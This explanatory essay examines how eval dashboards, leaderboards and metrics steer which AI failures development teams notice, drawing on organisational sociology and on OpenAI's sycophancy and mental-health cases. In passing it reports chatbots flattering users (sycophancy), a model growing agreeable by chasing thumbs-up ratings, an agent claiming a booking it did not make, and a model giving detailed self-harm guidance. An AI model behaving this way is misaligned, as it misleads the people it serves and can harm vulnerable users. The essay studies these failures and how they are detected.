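# How dashboards and leaderboards steer which AI failures teams notice

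## What it means for a team to notice a failure

Teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, learn about their systems' faults largely through numbers. They run evaluations (evals), which are repeatable tests that produce a score or a judgement. Many also consult benchmarks, which are shared, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, and leaderboards, which are public tables that rank systems by score. Once people are using a system, its makers track it on a dashboard, a screen that shows chosen metrics and usually updates continuously. A metric is any rule that turns behaviour or usage into a number.

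Teams rely on numbers because they cannot read everything. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot answering employees' questions inside a large company may receive hundreds of thousands of queries. Someone therefore chooses which tests to run, how to average the results and which figures to put at the top of the screen. Those choices may affect which failures a team finds, how soon it finds them and whether it acts on them. The size of the effect is hard to establish because a team can also miss or tolerate a failure for reasons unrelated to these choices.

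Whether behaviour counts as a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. One of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described test sessions in which the product did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted. The team's own standard fits best, so a failure is behaviour that the team would judge to be wrong if it examined it carefully. A missed failure is then something the team would have wanted to know about.

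### From training candidate to release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's release process. It is a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why nobody caught it sooner, written after OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. Other companies' processes differ in detail, but OpenAI's is a good guide to the general pattern.

To make a candidate for release, engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. At OpenAI, the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should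 behave. Teams often test many small changes separately before merging them, so they can't test the combination that users will get until after the merge.

The candidate then goes through offline evals, which are tests that involve no real users. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes their parts. A task consists of an input and a standard of success. A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the result. A transcript records everything the system wrote and did. OpenAI's evals produce scores for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats these scores as a proxy for how useful the model is to people, which is harder to measure. At Anthropic, a dedicated team owns the testing machinery, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run them, so the first people to read a score are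 often those who chose what to test.

Experienced staff also test the candidate model just by talking to it. OpenAI calls these sessions vibe checks, and they produce impressions instead of scores. OpenAI's testers are model designers who know the Model Spec well and rely partly on taste. The practice is common elsewhere. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, 12 of the 19 practitioners began their testing this way, though only three could explain with any clarity what they did.

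Safety tests have a different standing because some are release gates, which stop a launch if the model fails them. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, these gates dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. For models near the frontier of capability, it added checks for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find unknown faults.

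When a candidate looks good so far, the team runs an A/B test, giving it to a small share of real users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who keep the old version. The people deciding on the launch see totals, such as the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Anthropic rates this method highly for measuring what users actually do, but warns that it can take days or weeks and reveals little about why a metric moved.

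After launch, the team monitors error counts, usage and complaints. This catches problems that invented test cases miss, but only after users have run into them. Complaints are also sparse, come from a self-selected group, and rarely explain what went wrong.

### Recording, seeing and acting

For a team to notice a failure in the full sense, the failure must be recorded, a person must see the record, and someone with authority must act on it. A failure can be missed or dropped at any of these three steps.

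A record is anything a person could use to establish that the failure happened, such as a score, a log entry or a tester's note. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight. The reservation exists only if it is in the airline's database, so a team that keeps full transcripts but never checks the database has no record of a failed booking.

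A team sees a failure when someone reads the trace and recognises a fault in it. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first took CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce published research, it scored 42%. A researcher then examined the tasks and found several problems, including a grader that had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the test repaired and a less restrictive set-up around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%. The fault lay mostly in the test, but people can miss faults in a model the same way, by looking at its score every day without seeing what produced it.

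The interviews are most informative about how teams act on failures. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues that they collected results they could not turn into improvements. One asked the developers what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, the degree to which answers rest on the supplied documents. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". A young Black woman told another team that its training chatbot seemed patronising. The team believed her but could not tell from her complaint whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. The interviewees mostly build products on other companies' models, and the researchers found them through professional networks, so 17 of 19 is not an estimate for the industry. The interviews do show that a team can record a failure and recognise it without knowing how to fix it.

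### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea that organisations run short of attention before they run short of information is much older than modern AI. In a 1971 talk on how to design organisations for a world rich in information, the economist Herbert Simon said that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints his reasoning, which starts from a pair of rabbits that Simon's neighbours had bought for their daughter. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Likewise, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so most of the burden falls on them.

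Simon's example of getting this wrong was a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster printers, but Simon remarks that apparently no one asked whether the officials, including the minister, could read the larger volume. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces the passage.

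Simon's remedy was to treat an information system as a condenser, which takes in more information than it gives out. In the pages that the essay *Information and Attention* quotes, he says the crucial design question is how much information the system can keep away from everyone else. A dashboard that reduces a million conversations to six charts does what he recommended. So anyone who criticizes a dashboard for leaving things out needs to show that it leaves out the wrong things.

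The economist Martin Shubik, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, observed that one can easily swindle shareholders by giving them full accounts with footnotes they do not understand, so complete information does not protect people either. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist also on the panel, divided attention into a sequence of operations: recognising a target, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. He thought Simon valued leanness too much. On Caulfield's reading, Deutsch wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy, so that no single bottleneck could block an important piece of information. A vibe check that partly repeats an AI team's evals provides this kind of redundancy.

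William Ocasio turned Simon's early work into a theory of companies. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what a firm does depends on how it channels the attention of the people who decide. He builds the theory on three principles:

- Decision-makers act on the limited set of issues and answers they are focusing on.
- What they focus on depends on the situation they are in.
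- The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations they find themselves in.

What Ocasio calls channels, which include meetings, reports, customer surveys and budget requests, matter most in practice. A committee that meets in a factory is likely to talk about production, and the meeting's agenda and length determine which issues the committee considers and for how long. A launch review that opens with a table of eval scores is a channel in this sense, and so is the dashboard on a team's wall. Ocasio also pairs issues with answers, the available courses of action. This helps explain why the developers had no plan for a groundedness score of 0.5, which would have given them an issue but no answer.

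Ocasio relies on field experiments about littering by Robert Cialdini and collaborators as evidence that situations steer attention. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still where a single piece of litter lay in an otherwise clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. This setting is very different from an AI model launch, and Ocasio presents his model as a set of concepts and mechanisms, not a finished theory. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has become influential in research on strategy. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, summarises a related model in which people can attend to only one choice at a time and prefer choices that are close to a decision. If so, a team is more likely to attend to a launch due on Friday than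 to a slow-growing problem due for review next quarter.

### The argument and what it needs

Applied to AI teams, these ideas give a short argument:

1. Attention is scarce.
2. What a display shows gets the first share of it.
3. Every display omits some things and compresses others.
4. So teams notice some failures late because of the display, and not because the failures are minor.

Attention is scarce, and any display has to omit and compress information. The effect of compression is easy to underrate. One interviewee of van der Maden and colleagues, a data scientist working on content moderation, reported a system's quality as an F1 score because it was the easiest way to have one number. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of flagged posts that really are bad) and recall R (the share of bad posts that the system flags) by the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A filter with a precision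 of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 misses four bad posts in ten. A filter with those values swapped catches nine bad posts in ten, but four in ten of the posts it flags are innocent. Both filters score 0.72, so when F1 is the headline number, the one figure that stands for a system's overall quality, it doesn't show whether the system mainly misses bad posts or flags innocent ones.

An average can also hide where failures are concentrated. In 2026 Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic, or told people what they wanted to hear, when they asked it for personal guidance. The overall rate was 9%, but it was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. A dashboard showing only the overall rate would be accurate but would leave out the two higher ones.

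Some of the best evidence that people attend first to what is displayed comes from psychology. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could break down into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, asked people to judge how likely the various causes were and found them quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Splitting one branch into two raised its perceived importance. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, investigated why people don't fully transfer the probability of a missing branch to the branch for all other causes. Their experiment pointed to availability, the tendency to judge likelihood by what comes readily to mind, as a broad threat to such estimates, with ambiguous categories sometimes adding to the error. The parallel with dashboards is close, since a screen with four charts on speed and one on accuracy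 resembles a tree with one branch split into several. But the people in these studies were estimating probabilities from a diagram, while an AI team has months to correct its judgments, with help from colleagues and complaints from angry customers.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the failures designers choose to display are not always the most serious ones. If designers left only trivial failures off the screen, scarce attention and incomplete displays would do no harm. The premise is plausible where some failures are much easier to count than others. Because the conclusion is only about "some failures", a handful of cases could prove it. It is much harder to establish how many failures are affected and how much harm the delay in noticing them causes.

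### Two teams, one model

In a thought experiment, two teams have the same model, logs, skill, time and incentives. They differ only in their tool's default view, meaning what the tool shows, sorts by or computes before anyone changes a setting. Both teams can reach every log with a few clicks.

Suppose two teams monitor the same customer-service agent, which succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at any task, and the logs hold three attempts per task. The first team's dashboard shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeds, which is about 98% (1 − 0.25³). The second team's shows how often all three succeed, which is about 42% (0.75³). Anthropic calls these metrics pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, and recommends pass^k when customers expect the same result every time. Both figures are correct, but the second team would probably start investigating unreliable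 behaviour right away, while the first would probably turn to something else.

The display steers attention if teams with different displays differ more in which failures they find, or in the order they find them, than teams with the same display do. Testing this takes many pairs of teams, because even two teams with the same display would differ by luck.

A display D delayed the discovery of a failure f if the same team would have found f sooner with another feasible display D′, drawn from the same logs and requiring no more work to build or read. Without the limit on work, a suitable D′ would be too easy to find, because one can always imagine adding one more warning to the screen. Simon's foreign office is an example of what happens when such additions have no limit. Even a D′ that meets these conditions may delay the discovery of another failure that D would have caught early, so a display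 that delayed one discovery is not necessarily a bad display.

No two companies differ only in their dashboards or leaderboards, so researchers have to study approximations, such as a tool that changes its default view, an audit that breaks down an average, or a postmortem with enough dates to reconstruct who saw what.

### Rival explanations

When a failure reaches the public, a badly chosen display is only one candidate for the cause.

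The team may have seen the failure but cared more about a launch date, a gain in usage or a lower bill. A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described what happens when evaluators bring bad news late in a project: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." If this explanation is right, both teams in the thought experiment find the fault and ship it anyway. Evidence for it would be a warning recorded before the launch and a decision by someone who had read it. A display can also shape what the team prefers. If the gain in usage appears as a percentage and the fault as a paragraph expressing concern, the decision-maker sees both but may give the fault less weight.

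It is also possible that no feasible display would have shown the failure. Some behaviour appears only when very many people use a system, or when they use it for something new. OpenAI says that it cannot predict every issue and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone. To judge such a case, a reviewer would check whether the logs held enough evidence at the time, and whether anyone could have found it with reasonable effort without already knowing what to search for.

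Hindsight may make the failure look more visible than it was, because the writer of a postmortem knows which of many faint signals turned out to matter. In its own account, OpenAI writes in a passage beginning "Looking back" that its testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". Perhaps they had. But suppose testers voice vague unease before ten of twenty launches, and one of those ten is the only launch that goes wrong. Their unease about it will look like a prediction, although the other nine launches that worried them went well. Ruling out hindsight requires knowing what warnings preceded the successful launches, and postmortems seldom include those.

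More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. A fault may have been hard to see in March, easy to see in April with a different chart, and known in May to a manager who shipped anyway.

### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law and gaming are two better-known problems with metrics that are easy to confuse with the steering of attention. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version of his law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is one form of what sociologists call reactivity, in which people change what they do because someone measures them. In gaming, a person deliberately produces a number they know is misleading.

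Thumbs-up ratings can illustrate steered attention, Goodhart's law and gaming. If a team watches the rating every morning and therefore never opens the conversations about medication, the display has steered its attention, even though the rating may still accurately record what users liked. Goodhart's law applies if the team trains the model to earn thumbs-up and the model becomes more agreeable without becoming more useful, because the rating is then no longer a reliable sign of usefulness. An employee who runs the trial only among enthusiasts to get the launch approved is gaming the rating.

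The distinction matters for the remedy, because a team can keep a measure out of training and forbid every way of gaming it, and its members will still look first at whatever is on the first screen. In practice the two effects reinforce each other. Anthropic faced this risk when it built evals for web search in its Claude app. If a test checks only whether the model searches when it should, the team can't see needless searches, and improving the model against that test may produce one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team wrote some tasks that required a search and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval itself to get the balance right.

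## Why organisations trust numbers

Scarce attention explains why a team cannot look at everything, but not why a score should count for more in a launch meeting than an experienced tester's notes. Sociologists and historians have studied the general question for about thirty years, mostly in law schools, newsrooms and government agencies. Berman and Hirschman reviewed eight books on the subject in *The Sociology of Quantification* (2018) and found plenty of good work but no common theory. The strongest findings come from a few closely studied cases, so applying them to a company that trains chatbots takes some care.

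### Unlike things on one scale

Before anyone can rank or average two things, someone has to make them comparable. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". It turns different qualities into larger or smaller amounts of one thing.

Suppose a team scores its assistant out of 100 for helpfulness and again for safety, then combines the scores as 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety. A new version that gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 7 points of safety gets the same total, because each change is worth 2.1 points. Whoever chose the weights set that exchange rate, perhaps without realising it, and people who see only the total cannot tell that safety was traded for helpfulness. Espeland and Stevens also ask what is at stake when people call something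 incommensurable, which amounts to refusing to put it on a common scale. An example is a rule that no gain in helpfulness can make up for help with a biological weapon.

People argue openly about such choices while they are building a number. Berman and Hirschman observe that once the number is established and widely used, people stop noticing the choices. Some eighty years before their review, the designers of gross national product decided to leave out unpaid domestic work, and housework has never really entered the accounts since. Berman and Hirschman call this "data inertia", a term from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, meaning that the data an organisation already collects limit the measures it can build next. An AI team that inherits last year's dashboard probably inherits its omissions too.

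Reactivity, the change in people's behaviour when someone measures them, also complicates measurement. For example, a published ranking of surgeons may change which patients they agree to operate on. Such changes are often intended, since many managers publish targets to influence what people do.

### Where people distrust judgement

In *Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 1995, reissued in 2020), the historian Theodore Porter argues that people insist on impersonal rules when they distrust one another's judgement. He questions the usual explanation for the prestige of numbers, which is that they served the natural sciences so well. He restates his argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). Members of a close-knit group can rely on unspoken knowledge because they know whose hunches to take seriously. Strangers and rivals cannot do this, so they look for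 knowledge that will mean the same to everyone. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because it offers them such knowledge.

Accountants came to rely on numbers under outside pressure, though most people assume they simply like them. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone never inform investors enough and often mislead them, and that the public would do better to rely on professional interpretation. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything. As a result, accounts can be legal but thoroughly misleading, and an accountant who knows this will generally not add an opinion on whether the firm is sound. Porter sees the profession's exclusive reliance on numbers as a sign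 of weakness, because more powerful professions get to exercise discretion.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and waterways, went through something similar. For years the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations closely. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction began. Electricity companies and railways, which resented competition from public dams and canals, attacked the estimates in detail. The electricity companies, for example, complained that the Corps had exaggerated the value of its hydroelectric power by ignoring how demand varies over the day.

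The Corps' worst fight was with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice depended on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open quarrel lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, officials moved towards uniform methods and brought in economists to apply them. The agencies gave up some of their independence and their older ways of planning.

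Uniform rules displaced the engineers' judgement, which may have accounted for things that no formula did. But by putting figures on paper, the Corps exposed its assumptions to critics, who would have had much less to challenge in a bare statement that the dam was worth building.

Porter uses distrust to explain why some professions may report numbers and little else. He accepts that people also count for other reasons, that social scientists had sound scientific grounds for adopting statistics, and that wherever there is money there will be numbers. His evidence is historical and comes largely from American public life, where agencies faced hostile rivals and the courts, whereas a product team usually faces milder opposition.

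If his account holds for AI companies, testers' impressions will carry less weight the less well decision-makers know the testers, even if the impressions are just as good. Among five colleagues who have tested models together for years, "this one feels off" can be enough to delay a release. In a launch meeting with several departments, a manager may be unable to tell an expert's unease from a bad mood, but can understand a 2% rise in usage without knowing anyone involved. A comparison of small and large teams could test this prediction.

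Distance also affects how well a team knows its users. *the greatest number*, Triple Canopy's interview with Porter, cites his observation that statistics let American philanthropists and social workers of the early twentieth century study groups they did not know personally and often did not want to know. A team that knows its users mainly through a satisfaction rate is in much the same position, even if it means well.

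### What a ranking did to law schools

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools with a single formula. The sociologists Wendy Espeland, who had co-written the 1998 paper on commensuration, and Michael Sauder studied the consequences in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They conducted 136 interviews, reached representatives of 70 of about 190 schools, and visited seven. Espeland recalls in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) that law schools appealed to her partly because rankings were still fairly new, so long-serving staff could describe their schools before and after. Several people she approached praised the project but refused to let her study their school. The findings therefore depend a good deal on memory and on schools that were willing to talk.

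Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind the schools' reactions, one of which was the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two equally good schools are ranked 21st and 24th by chance. Applicants take the gap seriously, and the strongest choose the higher-ranked school. Its admissions figures improve and feed into the next ranking, so a difference that arose by chance becomes real. Sauder says that a change of one rank means nothing, though a change of ten may.

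The other mechanism was commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. Law schools had different missions, and some concentrated on training lawyers for public service. *U.S. News* applied one formula to all of them, though it could have compared only similar schools. This gave each school an exact position relative to every other, so a school could do everything well and still fall in the rankings because schools ranked near it had improved their figures.

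The study found that schools redistributed resources, redefined people's work and gamed the ranking. Berman and Hirschman, discussing Espeland and Sauder's later book on the same research, write that marketing became more important because it brought in applications and could raise a school's reputation score. The admissions and job placement offices gained power because they supplied the inputs to the ranking formula, but their staff also became easier to blame. Associate deans knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because the numbers were too low, and candidates for dean needed a plan for the school's ranking or reputation.

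A measure is easiest to game when everyone knows its formula. Berman and Hirschman give an example from Congress, where the budget office estimates a bill's cost over ten years. Supporters of the 2010 health reform added a long-term care insurance scheme that would collect premiums from the first day but pay no benefits for five years. Over ten years the scheme appeared to make money, which offset other costs in the bill. Over forty years it would have cost $2 trillion, and the government never put it into effect.

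Schools gave less attention to work the ranking did not reward, most visibly serving students whom other schools turn away. A school that admitted many of these students reported weaker entrance figures, and the formula did not count what it then did for them. Some schools defended the choice and explained a fall in rank as a result of their mission to underserved students. But on Berman and Hirschman's reading, the single scale left fewer niches for such goals. Espeland also reports a feeling among staff that the time and effort of producing material for the ranking should have gone to things more valuable to the school.

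The deans still saw what the rank left out. In the conversation published by Ossandón and colleagues, Sauder says that deans all had a lot to say about what was special in their schools. But they could not get applicants and other outsiders to look at anything except the rank, so they had to act on it. The ranking mostly interfered with how deans acted, rather than with what they recorded or saw. Sauder suspects that this may have changed. Deans who remembered life before rankings felt trapped by them, while those who took office later may simply accept them, though he calls this an open empirical question. If he is right, an organisation's leaders may at first know what its number leaves out, but that knowledge can gradually fade as new leaders take over.

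The effect also depends on having one dominant ranking. Business schools have several, and Espeland and Sauder found that the schools could emphasise whichever suited their strengths or how they saw themselves. This makes a low rank easier to tolerate, and perhaps easier to ignore when it is deserved.

### One dashboard in two newsrooms

For *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015), the sociologist Caitlin Petre studied dashboards from inside Chartbeat, a company whose software shows news organisations how people are using their sites, and two of its clients, the blog network Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. She observed Chartbeat's offices from August 2013 to January 2014, and conducted 22 interviews there, 30 at Gawker and 23 at the *Times*. She could not observe the *Times* newsroom. Chartbeat reviewed the 29 quotations and anecdotes from its offices before publication, but it left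 24 unaltered and did not see her analysis beforehand.

Chartbeat was proudest of the metrics it believed rewarded serious journalism, including engaged time (how long readers spend on a site's content) and recirculation (the share of visitors who go on to at least one more page). The company put both in the top left-hand corner of its new dashboard, but many clients preferred a speedometer-like dial that showed how many people were on the site from second to second. Petre compares the first kind of metric to vegetables and the second to candy. Many writers and editors at Gawker largely ignored the first kind.

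The prime position did not keep attention on engaged time, which complicates the idea that whatever comes first on a screen gets the most attention. One Chartbeat employee thought that editors watched the dial constantly because their livelihoods depended on traffic. Another, who wrote posts for the company blog that hardly anyone read, described the thrill of seeing a fourth reader join the other three. Since so little was at stake there, the live movement itself seems to have been part of the dial's appeal. If so, a usage chart that rises all day could hold an AI team's attention better than a weekly eval report, wherever the two are placed.

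The dial also stuck when a site exceeded the maximum number of simultaneous visitors its owner had paid for. One client with a cap of 2,000 said that when the dial showed 1,999, her team always imagined that the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150. Chartbeat kept this feature partly because clients enjoyed it. Its staff also tended to reassure clients about poor figures or steer them to better ones, and some small publishers gave up before their free trial ended because their numbers were so discouraging. A firm that sells dashboards has a commercial reason to make bad news easier to bear. An AI team that builds a dashboard for its own managers may have a similar reason, though Petre's study cannot show how common that is.

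Gawker made its traffic numbers public and tied them to pay. A screen called the Big Board displayed the most-read stories, and a leaderboard ranked writers by the visitors they had attracted in the previous 30 days, with green arrows for writers who were rising and red arrows for those who were falling. Sites that beat their monthly target for visitors received bonuses. Writers also had to bring in more than a thousand visitors for about every $20 of their salary, and those who fell short for long risked dismissal. Writers told Petre that they published more often to increase their traffic, which left less time for long, reported features.

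Then Gawker's management wanted writers to talk to readers in the comments, so it told them to join the discussion under at least 80% of their posts. Some said they could easily meet the target by writing "great point!". Management next offered a bonus for good participation but had no formula for awarding it, and staff questioned whether it was fair. They had accepted harsh judgements based on a traffic count but were suspicious of a reward that depended on someone's opinion, which fits Porter's account well.

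Many of the comments were hostile, and women and people of colour on the staff sometimes received harassment and threats. Some employees used traffic to protect themselves. One editor, who hated the commenters, kept screenshots of high visitor counts as a reminder of being good at the job, and reasoned that readership would not keep growing if the site were going downhill. This is an understandable defence against abuse but a poor way to judge criticism, because the number of readers doesn't show whether a particular complaint is correct. An AI team makes the same inference when it answers complaints about its assistant by pointing to growing use.

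The *Times* had software from the same company, though for years a more basic version, and used it very differently. Editors could generally see the traffic figures, but reporters saw only public lists such as the most-emailed stories. Editors feared that reporters would chase popular subjects, misread the data or use it to challenge editorial decisions. Some reporters read the figures over the shoulder of a colleague who had access.

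Editors meanwhile cited figures when they were useful. Before a World Series baseball game, one editor had to tell a reporter that he would be writing for the paper's baseball blog while two colleagues wrote for print. The assignment was already settled when the editor asked an analyst for traffic data to show the unhappy reporter that the blog would give him the larger audience. "If I need to prove a point, I go there," another editor said of the metrics. A manager at an AI company could similarly use a favourable score to defend a launch already decided on for other reasons. It would then be wrong to blame the score for any failure that followed.

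So an organisation's culture affects how it uses metrics at least as visibly as metrics affect its culture. The *Times* newsroom resisted web traffic metrics, but it had an older measure, which was how many of a reporter's stories reached the front page of the printed paper. An editor who had earlier worked there as an exclusively digital reporter recalled that her annual review mentioned only this number, which left out nearly everything she had been hired to do.

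Petre's evidence is strongest on what people looked at, how they felt about it and how they used it in arguments. She leaves it to future studies of the articles themselves to test whether metrics changed the news readers received.

### From deans and editors to AI teams

The clearest difference between law schools and AI teams is how much control they have over the numbers used to judge them. Espeland describes deans as accountable to an algorithm they did not construct. An AI team often builds its own dashboard and can add a missing chart within days. A company is in something like the deans' position only when it competes on a public leaderboard, so the law school study is better evidence about external rankings than about internal dashboards.

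Choosing its own metrics may help an organisation less than it appears to, though. Gawker chose its own and still struggled to reward anything it could not count. In early 2015 its owner, Nick Denton, announced that the traffic chart on the wall would come down, and that senior editors would choose the best stories to show on a screen and decide the bonuses. Petre advises some scepticism, because Denton had spoken before of caring less about traffic without changing the incentives much. An AI team that redesigns its dashboard but still promotes people for growth in usage will probably see little change.

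Doubts about a metric can also fade with time. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) combines Petre's fieldwork with Angèle Christin's 101 interviews and more than 500 hours of observation in eight newsrooms in New York and Paris. Many journalists thought traffic metrics were incompatible with good journalism when they arrived, but largely came to accept them over the 2010s. They did this by distinguishing good metrics from bad ones, citing excellent work that had also been popular, commissioning their own measures, treating clicks as a democratic voice for readers, or arguing that popular stories paid for serious ones. Some of these are sensible adjustments, but others could let a team stop worrying about a measure without improving it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened.

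This account may exaggerate the influence of numbers, because researchers tend to study famous ones. Berman and Hirschman point out that organisations ignore many of the figures they produce. A United Nations office put great effort into human rights indicators that, on Merry's account, never found an audience. An AI team may well ignore some of the charts on its dashboard too. Judgement without numbers can also fail. When New Jersey replaced bail hearings with risk assessments informed by an algorithm, its jail population fell by roughly 20% in six months, and the reviewers think the old system was so bad that even a biased formula may have improved on it. An AI team's metric should likewise be compared with whatever the team would otherwise rely on, which may be the impressions of a few people who happened to try the product that week.

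## Failures that no number tracks

A metric can only draw attention to what it counts. A coverage gap exists when a system repeatedly does something its makers would judge to be wrong and none of their metrics changes as a result. The behaviour may be in the logs, but nobody will see it there unless they happen to open the right conversation or a user's complaint gets their attention.

A failure can go untracked for several reasons, and each leaves different evidence. If nobody imagined the behaviour, old memos and test plans won't mention it, and it is hard to argue that a better dashboard was feasible. If people imagined it but found it expensive or awkward to measure, there should be proposals, pilot studies and arguments about privacy or definitions. Distress is awkward to measure, for example, because counting it means going through intimate conversations and deciding what qualifies.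 The behaviour may also fall outside every team's official remit, in which case no team's list of duties will include it. A fraud team, for example, isn't responsible for counting users who are losing touch with reality.

OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have each left enough documents and testimony to check against these patterns.

### What OpenAI's investigators searched for

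In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to investigate. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

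OpenAI had a team that searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. The team was not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that there were crises to detect, but because journalists collected them, they can't show how common such crises were or how often the chatbot caused them.

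The list of searches suggests that the gap came partly from what people were assigned to look for. Every item involves someone misusing the product or breaking the law, and a person in distress is usually doing neither. OpenAI's release gates also focused on malicious users.

The gap was narrower for suicide than for delusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's baseline safety metrics for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding". Offline evals of this kind don't measure how many real users raise the subject, or what the model tells them after hours of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Only in October 2025 did it announce that it was adding psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard tests.

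### Warnings from 2020 onwards

Some OpenAI employees had worried about vulnerable users five years earlier. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was an OpenAI customer, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

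In memos and on Slack, OpenAI employees argued about Replika's use of the company's technology. Krueger and others considered it risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. The subject came up again in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

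Krueger said this after the harm had become public, so hindsight may have sharpened the wording. But the tests, the memos and the policy change date from the time, and they are good evidence that people at OpenAI had imagined both emotional dependence and dangerous answers about self-harm. They are weaker evidence about delusions, because none of the 2020 warnings that the reporters describe concerned a chatbot persuading people that they had made a great discovery or could speak to spirits. Kwon may well be right that this was new to the company. The explanation that nobody could have known may therefore fit the delusions, but it doesn't fit the harms that employees had tested for.

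OpenAI's response in 2021 also helps explain why the gap remained. The company ended one customer relationship and banned one category of content, which dealt with the case at hand but didn't make anyone responsible for measuring dependence in later products.

### The study with MIT

The company first measured its users' emotional attachment in late 2024, after launching a more human-sounding voice mode. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report what researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found. They did three things:

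- They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier was a language model with a narrow question to answer, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers looked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence, and twenty narrower ones ran only when a related broad one had found something. No human read the conversations.
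- They surveyed users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from very heavy users of the voice mode.
- They recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations.

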